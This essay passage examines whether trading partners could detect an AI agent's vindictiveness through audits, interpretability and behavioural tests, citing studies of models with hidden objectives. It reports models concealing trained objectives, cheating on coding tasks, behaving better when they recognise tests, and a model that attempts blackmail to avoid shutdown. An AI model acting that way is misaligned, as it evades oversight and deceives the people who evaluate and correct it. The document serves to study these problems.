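Even the right code may reveal little about an AI agent. The code could be a short script that sends each offer to a language model and acts on the reply. How the agent treats an unfair offer then depends on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Someone with a copy of the weights can't simply look up a rule such as "reject anything below half". Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains to bridge the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

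Simulation avoids part of this difficulty, because a program can run its opponent without understanding it. The program would still need the opponent's full weights, enough computing power and the exact input the opponent would receive. If the opponent's replies involved chance, a single run would show only one possible reply.

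## Reading an AI model's dispositions by interpretability and testing

When an agent's conduct depends on a language model, others can find out how it would treat a cheat by putting the model in test situations and recording what it does, or by *interpretability*, which means studying the numbers inside the model while it runs. A vindictive disposition can deter cheating only if the other side can get an accurate, hard-to-fake reading of it before acting, and if the model still has the disposition when somebody cheats it.

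### Audits of models with hidden traits

Researchers can check an auditing method by training a model to have a secret trait and seeing whether the method finds it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the programs that score answers during training, and that hid this objective from users. For example, the model tended to add chocolate to recipes because it had learned that the programs favoured chocolate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams of human auditors found the hidden objective.

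Human auditors can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator instead. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model, made ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeded if any of them was right:

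| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that had the model continue many varied texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The honesty tool did harm because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Tools for looking inside the models raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group to audit. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by about 4 percentage points.

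A trading partner would have an easier task than the investigator in one respect, because it only has to test whether a system is vindictive. The investigator often had the relevant evidence but failed to come up with the right hypothesis. But the partner also has to know how often an audit would call a harmless system vindictive. The benchmark can't be used to estimate that rate, because every model in it has a hidden behaviour, and none of the 14 behaviours is vindictiveness.

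### Traits and words inside the model

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, measure character traits from a model's internal activity. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between the model's average internal activity in responses that show the trait and in responses that don't. A developer could presumably make such a vector for vindictiveness.

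Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compared readings of this kind with behaviour. He *fine-tuned* two small models, meaning that he trained the finished models further on a narrow set of examples, in this case medical advice. He varied the share of the advice that was subtly harmful. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the internal reading for power-seeking rose steadily with that share. When half the advice was harmful, the reading was 49% of the way from its level in the all-correct version to its level in the all-harmful version, and at three quarters it was 71% of the way.

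However, training on correct advice alone had already moved the reading about twice as far as the harmful advice then did. It had not made the model's answers more self-interested, so a high reading may mean only that somebody has retrained the model. To tell retraining from self-interest, an inspector would need a comparison model with similar but harmless training, which a trading partner is unlikely to have.

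Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for words instead of traits. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they estimated which internal pattern makes the model more likely to say it, now or later. They then checked which words' patterns were most active just before the model answered. In the model from Marks's exercise, "reward" and "bias" were among the top 25 words even on unrelated requests, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word ever appeared there in a comparison model without the hidden objective. In a second model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked near the top when it was about to write ordinary code.

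This is encouraging for detecting vengefulness in advance. A vindictive system may do nothing unusual until somebody wrongs it, but a disposition that a language model acquired in training may leave a trace even when nothing has triggered it. By contrast, people shown neutral photographs of ultimatum game responders could barely tell who would reject a low offer. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew what these models had learned, and therefore which words to look for. They also accept that the method might miss sufficiently practised misbehaviour.

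### What a positive reading is worth

Even a fairly accurate test may deter nobody if vindictive systems are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test for vindictiveness errs 10% of the time, in both directions. An AI system takes the merchant's place in the trust game, with *c* = 0.5 and *v* = 2, so a self-interested partner will again be honest if it sees more than a 25% chance that the system is vindictive. Out of 1,000 systems, the test gives these results:

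| Vindictive systems | Correct positive readings | False positive readings | Chance that a positive reading is right | Partner's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5%) | 45 | 95 | 32% | Be honest |
| 10 (1%) | 9 | 99 | 8% | Cheat |

The same test result deters cheating in the first population but not in the second. The threshold is a vindictive share of about 3.6%, ignoring anything the partner could infer from the system's willingness to trade.

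If only 1% of systems are vindictive, a positive reading would deter only if the test's error rate were below about 3%. Two positive readings from independent tests with 10% errors would also be enough, because they would raise the chance that the system is vindictive to 45%. But two tests of the same model may well make the same mistakes. For instance, if both respond to fine-tuning in general, the second adds little. Harsher revenge could also make up for a less accurate test. If the chance that the system is vindictive is 8%, revenge would have to take more than 12 from a cheat instead of 4.

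### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test can behave better than usual, as people may when they are being watched. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time, and the weakest models would do so 76% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In each of the three commercial families compared, the newest model did best.

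Models also mention suspecting that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate of such mentions rose from 20% to 80% over Claude Sonnet 4.5's training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such recognition changes what a model does. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a fictional job with access to a company's emails, which revealed that an executive was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then suppressed the internal patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The model now described the situation as a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still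 refused in the other 93%, usually on ethical grounds. Recognising the test therefore explains only part of its good behaviour, but a test that it recognised would have missed the blackmail attempts.

A model's written reasoning can reveal its intentions, but this evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor.

All this evidence concerns models that might look safer than they are. Deterrence creates the opposite incentive, to look vindictive without bearing the losses of taking revenge, as the farmers who learned to scowl did. The owner of an AI system has this incentive even if the system has no motives of its own. Persona vectors can strengthen or weaken a trait without retraining, so an owner might turn vindictiveness up for an inspection and down afterwards, much more easily than a person can learn to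 control their facial expressions.

### Who gets to see the reading

A developer can read its own model's internal activity, but Kaplan points out that outside evaluators of closed models usually can't, and neither can customers who use a model over the internet. They can only question the model and judge its answers. Even that requires a trading partner to know which model it is dealing with and what instructions the owner has given the model.

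An independent examiner could tell the partner how an AI model responds to being cheated. The Decoder reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in 2026 for mandatory testing of AI models by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A model could pass all four without anyone learning how it responds when a partner cheats it. To support deterrence, the examiner would have to test for this specifically and show the result to potential partners.

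Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a partner could in principle test it and inspect its internals directly. But the partner would still need proof that the owner is running that version and hasn't fine-tuned it, just as it would with shared code.

### After the inspection

Some changes to a disposition require no retraining at all. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and an operator can switch this off to save time and money. Kaplan asked his fine-tuned versions whether they would take resources or powers beyond what a task needed. The table gives the fall in properly restrained answers compared with the version trained only on correct advice, in percentage points:

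| Share of harmful advice in training | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

An inspector who tested the 75% version with reasoning on would have found nothing wrong with it. Even a few sentences of reasoning hid about four fifths of the change. Kaplan also checked whether the model was forming a bad intention in its reasoning and then concealing it. This was rare, and the model behaved about as well in its reasoning as in its answers.

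This does not show whether vindictiveness would respond in the same way. If it did, a system might forgive cheats with reasoning on and punish them with reasoning off, or the reverse. A certificate would then have to state the reasoning setting, and the owner would have to keep to it.

Longer-term changes are harder to control. Developers often update a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a study in which researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests that the helpful assistant people normally meet is a character that the model can drift away from.

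### Language models in punishment games

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve open-weight language models in several games that involve punishment. In the public-goods game, four agents each get 20 points a round and decide how much to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every agent 0.4 points, so a contribution raises the group's total but leaves the contributor with less. In some runs, agents could then spend 1 point to take 3 away from another agent.

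In human experiments, the option to punish raises contributions. Bin Tareaf could test its effect in nine models, and in four of them it significantly lowered final contributions, by up to 53% of what the agents could give. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishment. This correlation doesn't show which caused which, because low contributions may also have provoked punishment. Still, many of these agents paid to punish with no visible deterrent effect. Two models never punished, and the option made no difference to their contributions.

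Bin Tareaf also had models play the responder in an ultimatum game, with fixed offers ranging from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Some models accepted only offers above a threshold, as a vindictive responder would. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer. Two others rejected nearly every offer, which looks more like spite or confusion than revenge for an unfair offer.

In a second version, responders got 40 points whenever they rejected an offer, so a self-interested responder should reject anything lower. Only one of the twelve models, the only one specially trained in reasoning, set its threshold at 40. Qwen2.5-14B's threshold fell from 33 to 10. Making rejection profitable would not lead a responder with a stable wish to punish low offers to accept more of them. At least in this model, the rejections probably don't reflect a preference of the kind that the evolutionary models assume.

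Small changes to the instructions can affect behaviour as much as the payoffs do. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order cut Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes to presentation alone shifted behaviour significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes in content, such as telling the agent that it was self-interested, did so in 56 of 111. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step cut its cooperation by 99 points. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public-goods games. *Outraged AI* (2025) describes something closer to a taste for revenge, with language models putting emotion before cost when they enforce fairness.

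Bin Tareaf's models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and the largest commercial models may be more consistent. But the effect of content makes sense for any system that follows instructions. A partner therefore has to observe the model together with its instructions, because the same model could be vindictive for one owner and forgiving for another.

### What takes the place of selection

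In the evolutionary models, a type spreads because it earns more, but the number of copies of an AI system depends on its developer and customers, who may care about things other than how much it earns.

Training can give a model a disposition regardless of its payoff. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles if someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted. Training can also change dispositions by accident, much like a mutation. Kaplan cites work by Betley and colleagues in which a model that had learned to write insecure code also gave alarming answers to unrelated questions.

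Developers then choose which models to use and release. OpenAI says it now has an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra from internal use. A visibly vindictive model might well fail such a check, even if it struck good bargains. Developers could use better inspection to remove vindictive models before any trading partner dealt with them.

Customers come closer to selecting by material payoff, since a firm has reason to prefer the system that makes it more money. In the trust game, vindictive merchants did better than materialists when agents could recognise them and acted on it. A single release could also raise the share of vindictive agents above the threshold needed for vindictiveness to spread. If a developer's model handled a tenth of all trades, an update could take that share from zero to 10% in a day, and the next update could reverse it.

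Customers who select by earnings wouldn't necessarily choose vindictive systems, though. Suppose the test again errs 10% of the time, deals go wrong by accident 5% of the time, and four in five partner systems are honest by disposition while the rest are self-interested. A vindictive system that partners can read and that trades with everyone averages about 0.73 per partner. A forgiving system that trades only with partners who test as honest averages 0.63, because it turns some honest partners away and can't deter the cheats it lets through.

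Honest partners, however, do better with the forgiving system. They average about 0.95 in deals with it, even counting the deals they lose when the test misreads them, compared with 0.85 with the vindictive system, which takes 4 from them whenever they default by accident. If they can choose, they will go to the forgiving system and leave the vindictive one with self-interested partners, who bring it only 0.44 each. Inspection would then reward conditional cooperation. But if there is only one supplier, honest partners cannot switch, and the vindictive system keeps its advantage.
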